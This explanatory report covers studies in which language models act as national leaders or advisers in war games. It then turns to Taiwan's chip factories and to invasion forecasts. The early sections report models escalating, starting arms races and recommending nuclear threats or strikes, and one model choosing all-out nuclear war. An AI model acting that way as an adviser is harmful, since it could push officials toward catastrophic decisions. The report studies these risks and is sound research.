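Rivera and colleagues tested what language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, would do if they ran countries. In each simulation, one model played eight imaginary countries that interacted for 14 days. Each country could choose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to a nuclear attack. The researchers tried five models and three opening situations: a neutral one, an invasion and a cyberattack.

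All five models escalated, often suddenly, and tended to start arms races. In rare cases they used nuclear weapons. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that peaceful actions were still more common than escalatory ones. The most aggressive model, GPT-4-Base, was the only one not trained to follow human preferences, so it was a poor guide to the products governments would buy.

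These games had no human players for comparison. For *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth, Corso and colleagues recruited 214 national security experts, who formed 48 teams to advise an American president in a simulated crisis near the Taiwan Strait. In the scenario, Chinese militia boats surrounded an American carrier group, and then a new American AI weapon misfired and killed some of their crews. Three OpenAI models simulated teams facing the same crisis, in 80 games for each set-up.

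GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. The more advanced models matched the experts on fewer actions, ten for GPT-4 and nine for GPT-4o. Both chose to let the AI weapon pick targets more often than the experts did, but all three models also chose more often to hold fire unless fired upon. The simulated advisers hardly argued with one another, and describing them as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference. GPT-3.5 became more likely to fire on Chinese boats when its instructions included the president's priorities, one of which was to avoid escalation. An adviser that reacts this way is dangerous even if its recommendations look sensible on average.

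### What moves a model towards war

Games with many turns make it hard to see why a model chose force. In *The Prompt War*, Chupilkin (2025) asked GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to act as a national leader and rate its willingness to invade from 0 to 100. Chupilkin combined five scenarios with seven conditions, each with two settings, such as high or low public support, and ran each of the 640 resulting versions 100 times.

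The average score was 35. Strong public support raised it by about 26 points and a good chance of victory by 23. High military casualties lowered it by about 8 points and high civilian casualties by less than 6.

Two of the five scenarios closely resemble Taiwan. The model's average score was lowest, at 30, when it played the leader of a country that claimed a self-governing island. It was highest, at 43, when it played the leader of a country that the island had asked for help. These scores are less reassuring for Taiwan than they look, because all five scenarios ended with the same question. The defender was therefore asked whether to invade the island it had been asked to help, which makes the higher score hard to interpret.

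Chupilkin also tested four other models on a scenario that resembles Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Average scores ranged from 2 for GPT-4o to 39 for Claude Sonnet 3.5. A closing window of opportunity, the central idea in preventive war, made no significant difference to GPT-4o-mini but raised Claude's score by 19 points. Chupilkin stresses that similar factors influenced the models, but the differences look at least as important for a government choosing an adviser.

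### Nuclear crises between newer models

Payne set three newer models against each other: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. In 21 games totalling 329 turns, each model led a nuclear-armed state in a crisis loosely modelled on the early Cold War. On every turn, both sides announced what they intended to do and then chose one of 30 actions, which could differ from the announcement.

In 95 per cent of the games, at least one side reached the level of limited nuclear use. That figure may overstate how often the models used nuclear weapons, because some of the actions ranked above that level are threats. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, even when losing. Nuclear threats and strikes led the opponent to de-escalate only 25 per cent of the time.

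Deadlines changed the results. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games against the other two models when there was no deadline, mostly because they exploited its restraint. It won six of its eight games against them when there was a deadline, and they often failed to predict the change in its play. In one game, Gemini wrote that GPT-5.2's earlier bluffs might be hiding a real strike, but still predicted only another threat.

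Three players reached all-out nuclear war, but only Gemini chose it. GPT-5.2 reached it twice because the game sometimes replaced a nuclear-level action with a more extreme one, to simulate accidents. The forum post *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* took its title from this result to show how misleading an accurate headline about the experiment could be.

The game's rules encouraged escalation. The side that acted more forcefully gained territory, and won the game if its lead grew large enough. Heavy fighting wore down both armies, but civilian deaths didn't count against the winner. In the scenario where Gemini chose all-out war, Payne had told both players that whoever struck first would probably survive and that hesitating meant annihilation. A human player given the same instructions might well have attacked too.

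### How much depends on the rules

League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, got a very different result from a similar crisis. Their AI players chose their own goals and could propose any move. The players avoided war, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons, and used nuclear weapons only after League and Dawson told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and can't tell whether the goals or the freedom to propose moves made the difference. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, suspect that escalation comes from the training data, because strategists have written far more about threats and resolve than about backing down.

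Touchent (2026), *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, also put nine models in the role of adviser and told them that their leaders expected to win a strategy game. A nuclear strike guaranteed victory, and the enemy couldn't retaliate. When neither side was ahead, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93 per cent of runs with an English prompt but only 17 per cent with a Japanese one. Five of the nine models launched in most runs whatever the language.

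*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), the largest test so far, questioned models directly instead of using a game. It collected about 380,000 recommendations from eight models, asking each question five times. In the crisis scenarios, the models could recommend no escalation, a conventional or nuclear threat, or the use of conventional or nuclear force. Depending on the model, 8 to 23 per cent of answers recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use, but almost all of these were threats.

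GPT-5.2 took part in all three of the experiments below, with very different results.

| Experiment | Role of GPT-5.2 | What the rules rewarded | Nuclear use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payne | Head of state | More forceful action than the opponent's | 64% of games, counting threats ranked above limited use |
| Touchent | Adviser to a state that must win | A strike with no possible retaliation | 93–100% of runs |
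| Jensen and colleagues | Adviser in a crisis | Nothing | Less than 2% of answers |

The percentages aren't directly comparable, because a game's many turns give the model many chances to use nuclear weapons. Even so, no single number describes how aggressive GPT-5.2 is. The experiments do show that instructions and rules strongly affect its behavior, and officials will write the instructions in a real crisis.

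Playing a head of state also differs from advising one. Real leaders can question the advice, ask someone else or ignore it, and they and their families could die if they get it wrong. Jensen and colleagues leave to future research whether the models' tendencies change the decisions people make with their help. RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises had human players but explored how officials would respond to news about AI.

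Inconsistent advice may be the more immediate problem. When Jensen and colleagues asked models each crisis question five times, they got the same answer every time on only 43 per cent of the questions. On 24 per cent, a model's five answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear options. If a model recommends a nuclear threat one time in five, an official who wants that answer and asks five times has a 67 per cent chance of getting it at least once. The official can then present it to the president as the AI's view.

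### How AI could calm a crisis

Careful instructions can make the advice less aggressive. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) repeated part of Rivera and colleagues' experiment using a small model, Mistral-7B, and ran each version ten times. Asking the model to think about de-escalation before it acted cut the average escalation score by 57 per cent and eliminated nuclear attacks. Making its answers less random cut the score by 48 per cent. The countries still escalated somewhat, and the study tested only one model. The remedy also depends on officials wanting to de-escalate, since someone could just as easily ask for the strongest case for attacking.

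AI could also advise leaders against continuing a failing plan. In *Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (2025), a business experiment, a model advised an executive on whether to put more money into an earlier investment. When the investment had done badly and the executive wanted to spend more, the model supported doing so in none of 500 cases. An adviser like that could help a leader whose blockade was going wrong. But the model may just have been contradicting the executive. When the investment had done well, it supported spending more in about 86 per cent of cases if the executive wanted to move the money elsewhere, and in only 6 per cent if the executive wanted to spend more.

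Panda and Reddie think AI is better used to help people think through how an enemy might respond. For example, a staff could ask a model for five innocent explanations of a Chinese ship's movements and check each one against the evidence. This would give the staff more explanations to consider without letting the model choose between them.

The clearest benefit of AI may be in screening out false alarms. Suppose a missile-warning system gives ten false alarms for every real attack. Any one alarm then has a 9 per cent chance of being real, which is above the 5 per cent threshold at which striking first looked worthwhile in the earlier calculation. If AI correctly dismisses nine of the ten false alarms and never dismisses a real attack, leaders can ignore most alarms. But half of the alarms that remain are real, so a remaining false alarm would be much more convincing. The AI also needs a separate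 source of information, because if it relies on the same faulty sensor, it may confirm the error.

### Promises of human control

In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed the need for humans to keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. By August 2026, Jensen and colleagues counted seven of the nine nuclear-armed states as having promised this in some form: the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India and Pakistan, but not Israel or North Korea.

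These promises are worth having, especially because an automatic launch could turn one faulty warning into a nuclear war. But no country can easily inspect another's launch system, and Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would keep them. Even if they all did, AI could still judge the warning, choose the targets and write the list of options before a human gave the final order. A war over Taiwan would also probably begin with conventional weapons, which these promises don't cover.

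## Taiwan's chip factories as a reason for war or for restraint

Taiwan's factories make most of the world's advanced AI chips, and any war over the island would be fought around them. A country with more of these chips can train and run more AI, so Taiwan now matters to the balance of power as well as to national pride. Some people think the factories discourage war because neither side would risk them, while others think they give China a reason to start one.

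### What Taiwan makes

Companies such as Nvidia design AI chips but pay others to manufacture them. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. It makes a few of them abroad, so Taiwan's own share is slightly lower. Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* puts Taiwan's share of the most advanced logic chips, the kind that do the calculating, at about 90 per cent. In the wider market for chips made for other companies, which includes simple chips, TSMC had a 72.5 per cent share in the second quarter of 2026, Focus Taiwan reported.

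AI chips are made in two main stages. In fabrication, a factory prints circuits onto a silicon wafer. In advanced packaging, another plant mounts the finished pieces of silicon and fast memory close together so that they work as one processor.

TSMC has begun to move fabrication to Arizona, where its first factory has made 4-nanometre chips in volume since late 2024 (a smaller nanometre figure means newer technology). GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026) gives the rest of the schedule. Builders finished the second factory in 2025, but TSMC doesn't expect it to make 3-nanometre chips in volume until the second half of 2027, because it must first install the equipment and get the line working reliably. The third should follow by the end of the decade. Chen (2026), in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*, reports that its equipment will start arriving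 only in September 2027. The fifth factory has no public date.

Packaging is further behind. *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target* (Powers-Riggs and Bresnick, August 2025) reported that even chips made in Arizona had to go back to Taiwan to be packaged. TSMC started early work on an Arizona packaging plant in 2026 and hopes to offer CoWoS, the packaging method that most leading AI chips use, there before 2029 (Phoenix Business Journal, *TSMC breaks ground on advanced packaging facility in north Phoenix*, 2026). Its ten-year agreement with the American company Amkor could add more capacity (Chen, *Amkor alone cheers 10-year TSMC packaging deal in Arizona*, 2026). But TSMC is also building one of the world's largest packaging bases in Chiayi, in southern Taiwan (Morningstar, *TSMC Expands Advanced Packaging Capacity in Southern Taiwan*).

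The Trump administration wants American factories to meet 40 per cent of US demand for advanced chips by January 2029, when Trump's term ends. Taiwan has called shifting 40 per cent of chip capacity "impossible". TSMC has raised its planned investment in Arizona from $12 billion to $265 billion, which will eventually add a lot of American capacity. But J. Travis Mosier, a former Commerce Department official, told AmCham Taiwan's *How Long Can Taiwan Ride the AI Wave?* (2026) that the company "will always keep the crown jewels in Taiwan". Powers-Riggs and Bresnick thought the United States was unlikely to become much less dependent on Taiwan's chip industry before 2030, and nothing in the 2026 schedules suggests they were too pessimistic. In a war before 2028, the United States would still depend heavily on Taiwan for chips.

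### The silicon shield

Many people in Taiwan hope this dependence protects them, an idea known as the silicon shield. A war would probably stop the factories, which would hurt China's economy and give the United States a reason to defend the island. In Fearon's model, the factories make war more harmful to both sides, so there are more deals that both would prefer to fighting.

The best evidence for the shield concerns the whole economy rather than AI. *Geopolitics of AI*, by the research group Epoch AI, traces chips through the industries that buy from one another and estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to chip supply shocks as the United States. Chinese factories put chips into phones, cars and machines, so a shortage would hurt them even if China had no AI industry.

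The shield would be weaker if China could capture the factories in working order. Vision of Humanity warns that controlling Taiwan's chip industry would give Beijing more leverage over the world economy than any country has had in recent history. The forum post *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* predicts instead that one side or the other would destroy much of the industry in a war. It also points out that much of TSMC's advantage lies in what its engineers know. Those engineers might refuse to work for the conquerors, and foreign suppliers could stop maintaining the imported machines that the factories rely on. China would therefore be unlikely to gain many chips by conquering the island.

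The factories in Arizona weaken the American half of the shield, because the United States has less reason to fight for Taiwan as it makes more chips at home. The Stimson Center reports that the American push to move production has made people in Taiwan trust the United States less and doubt the shield. If Beijing also comes to doubt that the United States would defend Taiwan, an invasion becomes more tempting but less likely to lead to a war between the United States and China.

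### A reason to attack

Powers-Riggs and Bresnick argue that the chip factories thought to shield Taiwan could become a target. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022, so China gets much less from Taiwan's best factories than the United States does. If Chinese leaders feared that the United States was about to gain an insurmountable lead in AI, they might see stopping those factories as a way to slow the United States down. This would work best before factories in Arizona could replace Taiwan's, so China's opportunity would shrink over time, which can lead to preventive war.

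*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a fictional but detailed forecast of a race to superintelligence. Scott Alexander, whose predictions for 2028 had treated AI and Taiwan as separate subjects, helped to write it. In 2026 in the scenario, members of the Chinese Communist Party discuss blockading or invading Taiwan to cancel out the West's advantage in chips. By August 2027, China has 10 per cent of the world's AI computing power and American companies have 70 per cent. Chinese hawks urge action against Taiwan, which still supplies more than 80 per cent of America's AI chips, while doves would rather steal another American model.

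The figures for computing power were good forecasts. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that 72 per cent of the AI computing power built since 2022 had gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China. The accuracy of the figures doesn't show that Chinese leaders draw the same conclusion from them as the hawks in the story do.

The hawks also propose their plan late in the scenario, four months before superintelligence arrives in December 2027. If the stock of chips triples every year, it grows by about 44 per cent in four months, so cutting off all new chips on the first day would leave the Americans with about 30 per cent less computing power than they would otherwise have had. That might delay a project so close to success, but would probably not stop it. To do much more, China would have to strike the data centres themselves. Attacking Taiwan's factories makes more sense in a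 race that lasts for years.

### Who would lose more computing power

If the factories stopped, chips already in data centres would keep working, but the supply of new chips would fall. The loss would add up quickly, because the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*.

Suppose the world has 100 units of computing power when the factories stop, of which the United States has 72 and China 10. In a normal year, the stock would triple, adding 200 units. Nvidia accounts for a little over 60 per cent of the world's AI computing power, so it might supply about 120 of the new units. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, the main Chinese producer, will make less than 4 per cent as much as Nvidia in 2026, or about 5 units. To keep the example simple, the last row of the table assumes that the United States gets no new chips and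 China gets only Huawei's.

| Situation | United States | China | American lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 72 | 10 | 7 to 1 |
| A year later, shares unchanged | 216 | 30 | 7 to 1 |
| A year later, export controls block all foreign chips | 216 | 15 | 14 to 1 |
| A year later, no chips from Taiwan | 72 | 15 | 5 to 1 |

Compared with a normal year, the United States loses 144 units, which leaves it with a third of what it expected, and China loses 15, which leaves it with half. The United States therefore loses more, both in units and as a share of what it expected.

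But China would still be far behind. Huawei would need more than 12 years to close the gap of 62 units at 5 units a year, or about four years if it doubled its output every year. A commenter on the forum post *AI 2027 versus World War 2027* suggests that China could roughly match the United States in computing power by cutting off the American supply of chips from Taiwan. On these figures, that would require both a long stoppage and very fast growth in Chinese output.

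Nobody knows how long the stoppage would last. *Taiwan war timelines* cites one estimate that other companies would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC, and another that world production of processors could fall to the level of the early 2000s for perhaps 15 years. China would gain little from a 20-month disruption but might overtake the United States during a 15-year one.

It is also unclear how much Arizona could contribute. If it and other factories supplied a tenth of the new chips the United States would normally receive, the United States would have 86 units after a year and a lead of nearly 6 to 1. But Apple alone is taking more than 100 million chips from Arizona in 2026, and the public figures don't show how much of the factory's output is AI chips or how much could be packaged without Taiwan.

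China's 5 units are just as uncertain. Huawei needs foreign memory chips, and Epoch AI thinks that without them its output could be only about 1 per cent of Nvidia's by 2028. A war would probably cut off that supply. Each country might also use cyberattacks to disable the other's remaining factories, which would leave both with only their existing chips and preserve the American lead.

Even the starting figures are estimates. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips. Epoch AI estimated the amount smuggled in two ways, from reports of chips leaving legitimate supply chains and from the market for smuggled chips inside China. The results overlapped, but ranged from 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents (a unit based on Nvidia's H100 chip).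 The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total.

### What export controls change

In the third row of the table, controls keep every foreign chip out of China, so China has 15 units after a year whether or not Taiwan's factories stop. A stoppage would cut the American lead from 14 to 1 to 5 to 1 without reducing China's computing power. Strict controls therefore widen the American lead in peacetime but also increase what China could gain by ending production in Taiwan.

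The United States both loosened and tightened its controls on chip exports to China in 2026. In January the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the controls, stopped presuming that it would refuse licences to sell Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China, and began reviewing applications case by case (*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). In May it confirmed that foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies also need licences for advanced chips (*BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements*, 2026).

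Chinese companies could still rent computing power from data centres abroad, but a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts this. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre, or a group of linked ones, that provides Chinese companies with more computing power than roughly 760 H100s, which is very few by the standards of modern AI. Data centres that already exceed this limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence or risk losing access to future exports. The rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for some American customers.

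A Chinese company that rents chips in Malaysia benefits from TSMC's factories even if it can't import any chips. If the rule ends that arrangement, China will have less to lose from a war, and the shield will be a little weaker. Neither of Epoch AI's estimates of China's share includes rented computing power, so it is hard to judge how much weaker. BIS may also grant licences or change the rule after public comments close in January. Smuggling limits the effect too, because it gives China an interest in Taiwan's production however strict the rules are.

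The controls may also affect what Chinese leaders believe about American intentions. BIS (2026) described the rule as protecting "super intelligence" chips from companies that get round the limits on shipments by using computers in third countries. If Chinese leaders already feared an American breakthrough, they could read the phrase as confirmation that Washington was trying to keep superintelligence for itself, though they might also dismiss it as marketing.

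If China made more of its own chips, it would depend less on Taiwan, so the island's factories would deter it less, and it could catch up faster if they stopped production. But it would also have less reason to fear falling behind for good. At present its output is too small for any of these effects to be strong. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has only 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Unless that changes very quickly, an attack before 2028 could slow the United States but not put China in the lead.

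### If Beijing's aims are political

Chips may hardly matter to China's decision about whether to go to war over Taiwan. China had claimed the island for 38 years before Morris Chang founded TSMC in 1987, and would presumably still claim it if the factories moved. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick worry about the factories becoming a target but expect politics to matter most. They also list reasons for Xi to wait, including a fragile economy and corruption scandals in the armed forces.

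*Taiwan war timelines* argues that a war could easily start for other reasons before either government takes AGI seriously. In that case, export controls and Huawei's output would have little effect on the probability of war, though a war would still slow AI progress everywhere.

This seems the most convincing account of an invasion. It would be strange for Chinese leaders to risk their rule on an invasion mainly to deny America chips, when it might fail and America would keep its lead in installed chips anyway. Chips could matter more in deciding whether to blockade the island. The factories need imported fuel and materials, so a blockade could stop them without destroying them, and China could offer to lift it in return for concessions. *Taiwan war timelines* suggests that the United States might agree to loosen export controls or even give China access to chipmaking technology. But a blockade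 that cut off most of America's new AI chips would also give the United States a much stronger reason to break it by force, which could start a war that neither country had planned.

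## What has moved the Taiwan forecasts since 2022

On Metaculus, the estimated chance that China will invade Taiwan before 2028 halved during 2025. In 2026, American officials also became less worried about an early invasion. The forecasters' stated reasons are mostly about Chinese generals, Taiwanese elections and the difficulty of a landing, so advances in AI were probably not behind these changes.

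### The Metaculus forecast falls

When Metaculus added 2028 to its Taiwan invasion question during 2025, the 2028 forecast was 20 per cent. It was down to 12 per cent by 26 October and 10 per cent by 16 November. It was still 10 per cent on 18 November, when the question had 886 forecasters.

Part of this fall reflects only the passage of time, because a forecast with a deadline should shrink as less time is left for the event to happen. One forecaster on the RAND Forecasting Initiative site, who saw a 1 per cent chance of an attack on Taiwan's main island between September 2025 and March 2026, labelled some changes "update for passage of time". But even if the Metaculus figure of 20 per cent dates from the first day of 2025, time alone would have lowered it only to about 15 per cent by late October. The other three points of the fall to 12 per cent must have come from something else, such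 as news, as must nearly all of the fall from 12 to 10 per cent in three weeks.

It is hard to say which news moved the forecast. In late October, two of the three headlines beside the question reported Trump's remark that China didn't want to invade. By mid-November the headlines were more alarming, with a Chinese warning about American arms sales and a row between China and Japan over Taiwan, but the forecast had fallen. The "key factors" that forecasters vote on don't explain the fall either. In November the top three on Metaculus were China's new landing barges, Xi's re-election as party leader and Taiwan's domestic politics, and voters thought all three made an invasion more likely.

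### What bettors pay

People also bet on whether China will invade Taiwan, using real money on Polymarket's *Will China invade Taiwan by December 31, 2027?* (2026), which opened in March 2026, and play money on Manifold's *Will China invade Taiwan before 2027*. Project Muninn (2026), Struct and Orrery's *Will China invade Taiwan by December 31, 2027?* recorded more Polymarket prices.

| Source | Date in 2026 | Deadline | Chance of invasion |
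|---|---|---|---|
| Project Muninn (real money) | 11 April | End of 2026 | 9% |
| Manifold (play money) | May | End of 2026 | 7% |
| Struct (real money) | June | End of 2026 | 6% |
| Polymarket (real money) | Mid-May | End of 2027 | 18% |
| Struct (real money) | June | End of 2027 | 15% |
| Orrery (real money) | 29 July | End of 2027 | 13% |
| Manifold (play money) | May | End of 2029 | 32% |

Between April and June, the real-money price for the end of 2026 fell from 9 to 6 per cent. The passage of time alone would have lowered it to about 7, so bettors had learned very little. Between May and July, the price for the end of 2027 fell from 18 to 13 per cent, while the passage of time alone would have lowered it to about 16. The remaining 3 points or so may reflect news or just noise. Bettors had traded only $16,400 in the 24 hours before the July price, so a few of them could have moved it.

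The July price was still higher than the Metaculus forecast from the previous November, even though the deadline was the same and eight fewer months remained. One reason is that the real-money market is worded to pay out if China begins an offensive to take any inhabited territory that Taiwan governs, including Kinmen, while Metaculus forecasters are mainly concerned with the main island.

Another reason is the cost of tying up money. Someone who bet against an invasion in July paid 87 cents to receive a dollar 17 months later. For a person who could safely earn 4 per cent a year elsewhere, that bet was worthwhile only if they thought the chance of an invasion was below about 8 per cent. The price can therefore stay at 13 per cent even if many careful traders think the chance is 9 or 10 per cent. A company with a factory in Taiwan might also bet on an invasion as insurance, and pay more than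 it thinks the bet is worth.

A related market suggests that the invasion prices are too high. In June, bettors put the chance of any military clash between China and Taiwan before 2027 at about 9 per cent, according to Struct. That is only three points above their price for an invasion. Since an invasion would presumably involve a clash, the two prices imply that two out of three clashes would be invasions, which is hard to believe.

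A clear advantage of real-money markets is that they attract informed bettors. *Prediction Market Odds* (Francis, 2026) reports that large bets on unlikely military events win 52 per cent of the time on Polymarket, far more often than long shots should, and that leaks of classified information may be the reason. An insider's bet would be most informative in the last days before an attack, and much less useful for judging the risk a year ahead, when Beijing may not have decided whether to attack.

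Play-money traders risk no real money, so they have less reason to correct a bad price. But their 7 per cent for the end of 2026 was between the two real-money prices, even though only 24 people had traded. They look more pessimistic about later years, as the two play-money prices together imply a risk of about 10 per cent a year from 2027 to 2029, about twice the rate the Metaculus crowd expected up to 2028. On the longer Manifold market, one trader thought American concessions to Russia would encourage Xi, and another cited Xi's comment that the Taiwan issue can't pass from one generation to the next. A third quoted a 2025 estimate by the forecasting group Sentinel, whose members put the chance of an attempted invasion by 2030 at 43 per cent, with individual answers from 20 to 70 per cent.

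Some of the traders are now AI systems. In March 2026, a team of three agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 argued on Manifold that traders might be confusing a major crisis with a full-scale invasion, which is a good point but unrelated to AI.

### Blockades and a war with the United States

Forecasts of a blockade did not fall along with forecasts of an invasion. In both October and November 2025, the Metaculus crowd gave a full-scale blockade a 40 per cent chance before 2030 and a 70 per cent chance before 2035. If the yearly risk is constant, the chance of a blockade before 2028 is about 23 per cent, more than twice the chance of an invasion. Forecasters may have come to doubt that China could land an army while still expecting it to put pressure on Taiwan. However, the question had only about 90 forecasters, and some may not have looked at it for months.

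At least one forecast of this kind has risen. Continuum Economics' *Taiwan*, a note from August 2026, put the chance of a full Chinese quarantine of Taiwan's shipping in 2027 or 2028 at 20 per cent, up from 10 to 15 per cent, because China's coast guard had recently been questioning ships by radio. The note put the chance of China going beyond radio requests at more than 50 per cent. It treated a full quarantine as an alternative to a blockade or invasion, but warned that investors would fear a quarantine could lead to either.

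A forecaster ranked in the top hundred on Metaculus took the opposite view in 2025 and thought a blockade less likely than the crowd did. The forecaster argued that a blockade could take six months or more to work, giving other countries time to rally to Taiwan, so Beijing would prefer something quick that the world had to accept. The forecaster put the chance of an invasion within ten years at roughly 25 to 37 per cent, citing China's military build-up, Taiwan's weak defences, rising nationalism and India's growth. Within about a decade, India might be strong enough to threaten China's border during a war over Taiwan, which gives Beijing a reason to act before then.

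The same forecaster was less worried than the crowd about a great-power war.

| If China invades Taiwan | This forecaster | Crowd |
|---|---|---|
| The United States intervenes | 50% | 62% |
| China attacks the United States, if it intervenes | 40% | 70% |
| Both happen | 20% | 43% |

The lower figure for intervention reflects the Trump administration's reluctance to fight for other countries. The forecaster didn't lower it further because China might attack American bases at the start, which would leave Washington little choice but to fight. The forecaster also noted that China has taken part in far fewer wars since 1949 than the Soviet Union and Russia have. The forecaster discussed AI only as something a war would make more dangerous, by ending cooperation between Washington and Beijing on its risks.

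### What American officials think

In its annual report on China's military, published on 23 December 2025, the Pentagon said China expects to be able to win a war over Taiwan by the end of 2027 (Breaking Defense, 2025). It also said China was refining options to take the island by "brute force" (Taipei Times, 2026). But the Pentagon's analysts thought Chinese leaders were still unsure whether their forces could seize Taiwan while holding off the United States (Taipei Times, 2025).

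Three months later, the American intelligence agencies published their annual threat assessment, which ODNI announced in *DNI Gabbard Releases 2026 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026). They judged that Chinese leaders "do not currently plan" to invade in 2027 and have no fixed timeline for unification. They also wrote that Chinese officials knew a landing would "carry a high risk of failure", in a passage quoted in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Intelligence* (2026). Focus Taiwan reported that the agencies expected China to keep working towards unification in 2026 without a conflict.

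Fox News called this a shift from the warnings about a "Davidson window", but the shift is smaller than it sounds. Admiral Davidson, the CIA and the Pentagon were mostly describing what China's forces would be able to do, while the 2026 assessment is about what China's leaders intend, so both can be right. The word "currently" is important because intentions can change much faster than fleets.

The most specific official view appeared on 1 October 2026 in a Reuters report, which The Straits Times published as *US sees Chinese invasion of Taiwan as unlikely before 2028* (2026). Two serving American officials, a former official and another person familiar with their thinking said an invasion before 2028 was increasingly unlikely, mainly because an anti-corruption campaign had delayed the armed forces' preparations and Beijing wanted to see who would win Taiwan's 2028 election. One official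 thought China had learned from the wars in Iran and Ukraine that an invasion must succeed quickly. The same official thought "way too many pieces" were not yet in place for what might be the hardest military operation since the Normandy landings.

All four spoke anonymously, and the administration they described has some interest in playing down the danger. Trump has held back a $14 billion arms package for Taiwan as a "negotiating chip" with Beijing, and the delay would be harder to defend if an invasion looked close. But outsiders can check part of the reasoning. China's exercises in 2025 were smaller and less threatening than in previous years, and returned only somewhat toward earlier levels in 2026.

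On 27 October 2026 General Ronald Clark, who commands US Army forces in the Pacific, said that the Davidson window was still relevant. Clark was Davidson's chief of staff in 2021 and helped prepare the original testimony. He meant the window as a deadline for American readiness and did not predict an invasion, according to *Could China Invade Taiwan In 2027?* (2026). An army has good reason to prepare for an invasion that has a 5 per cent chance of happening, so its planning date is weak evidence of how likely an invasion is.

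### The purges and the 2028 election

Xi has removed many of the commanders who would have to carry out an invasion. Erickson (2025), in *Department of War Just Released 2025 China Military Power Report*, listed widespread removals of generals and admirals, including some that nobody had reported before, among the Pentagon's main findings. In January 2026 the Communist Party accused Zhang Youxia, the highest-ranking general, of serious violations of discipline. By October, the seven-member Central Military Commission, which runs the armed forces, had only two active members, including Xi.

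The analyst Amanda Hsiao thinks that by purging its top commanders, Beijing has in practice given up the chance to invade for two years or more, according to a statement collected in Improve the News' *Will There be a Military Crisis in the Taiwan Strait in 2026?*. ICDS (2026), an Estonian think tank, went further in March and ruled out an attack in 2027, 2028 and perhaps 2029. Urmas Hõbepappel, another analyst on the Improve the News page, also expects a delay but warns that the new commanders will probably carry out Xi's wishes more enthusiastically. Losing its most experienced generals may make the army worse at invading, but may also leave nobody who dares to advise against an invasion.

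The Metaculus forecast halved before Zhang's fall in January 2026, so his fall can't explain the drop, though earlier removals may have contributed. Some analysts also expected peace for reasons unrelated to the purges. The Economist Intelligence Unit considers likely American intervention the biggest deterrent, and Asia Society describes an invasion as a major political gamble for Xi. Liu (2026), in *The Taiwan Strait is not on the verge of war*, points to heavy investment in Fujian, the province opposite Taiwan, as a sign that Beijing is in no hurry. This is weaker evidence, because one of the projects, an airport three kilometres from Kinmen, would also be useful in a war, and governments have often misjudged how soon a war would come.

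The officials who spoke to Reuters disagree with ICDS about 2028. They think Beijing may increasingly turn to force if the Democratic Progressive Party, which stresses Taiwan's separate identity, wins a fourth term in a row, and especially if President Lai Ching-te is re-elected. One of them expects 2028 to become "pretty sporty". Three of the four thought China might also wait for the American presidential election that November.

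Taiwan normally votes in January and inaugurates its president in May, so the result of the 2028 election would come just after the Metaculus deadline of 1 January 2028. A forecast of an invasion "before 2028" therefore leaves out the months that worry these officials most, while one for "by the end of 2028" includes them. Hsiao's two years also end in early 2028. If both the purge and the election are holding China back, their effects will fade at about the same time.

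### Warnings that have expired

Like O'Brien's and Minihan's dates, Admiral Gilday's window of 2022 or 2023 passed without an invasion. So did the first two deadlines on the Metaculus question, at the start of 2025 and the start of 2026, and the real-money betting deadlines of June and September 2026. In April, bettors had put the chances of an invasion by those last two dates at 4 and 7 per cent.

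Dates for China's readiness have slipped as well. Taiwan's defence minister said in 2021 that China would be able to invade by 2025. At the end of 2025 the Pentagon was still citing 2027, and American officials have since described delays.

Other forecast periods have not ended. Davidson's six years end in March 2027, and Mastro's prediction that China would certainly use some kind of force within five years also runs until 2027. Pottinger's ten years end in 2033. In a Council on Foreign Relations survey from December 2025, experts gave at least an even chance to a crisis between China and Taiwan during 2026. Less than a month of that period remains, but the outcome depends on whether the coast guard's actions count as a crisis.

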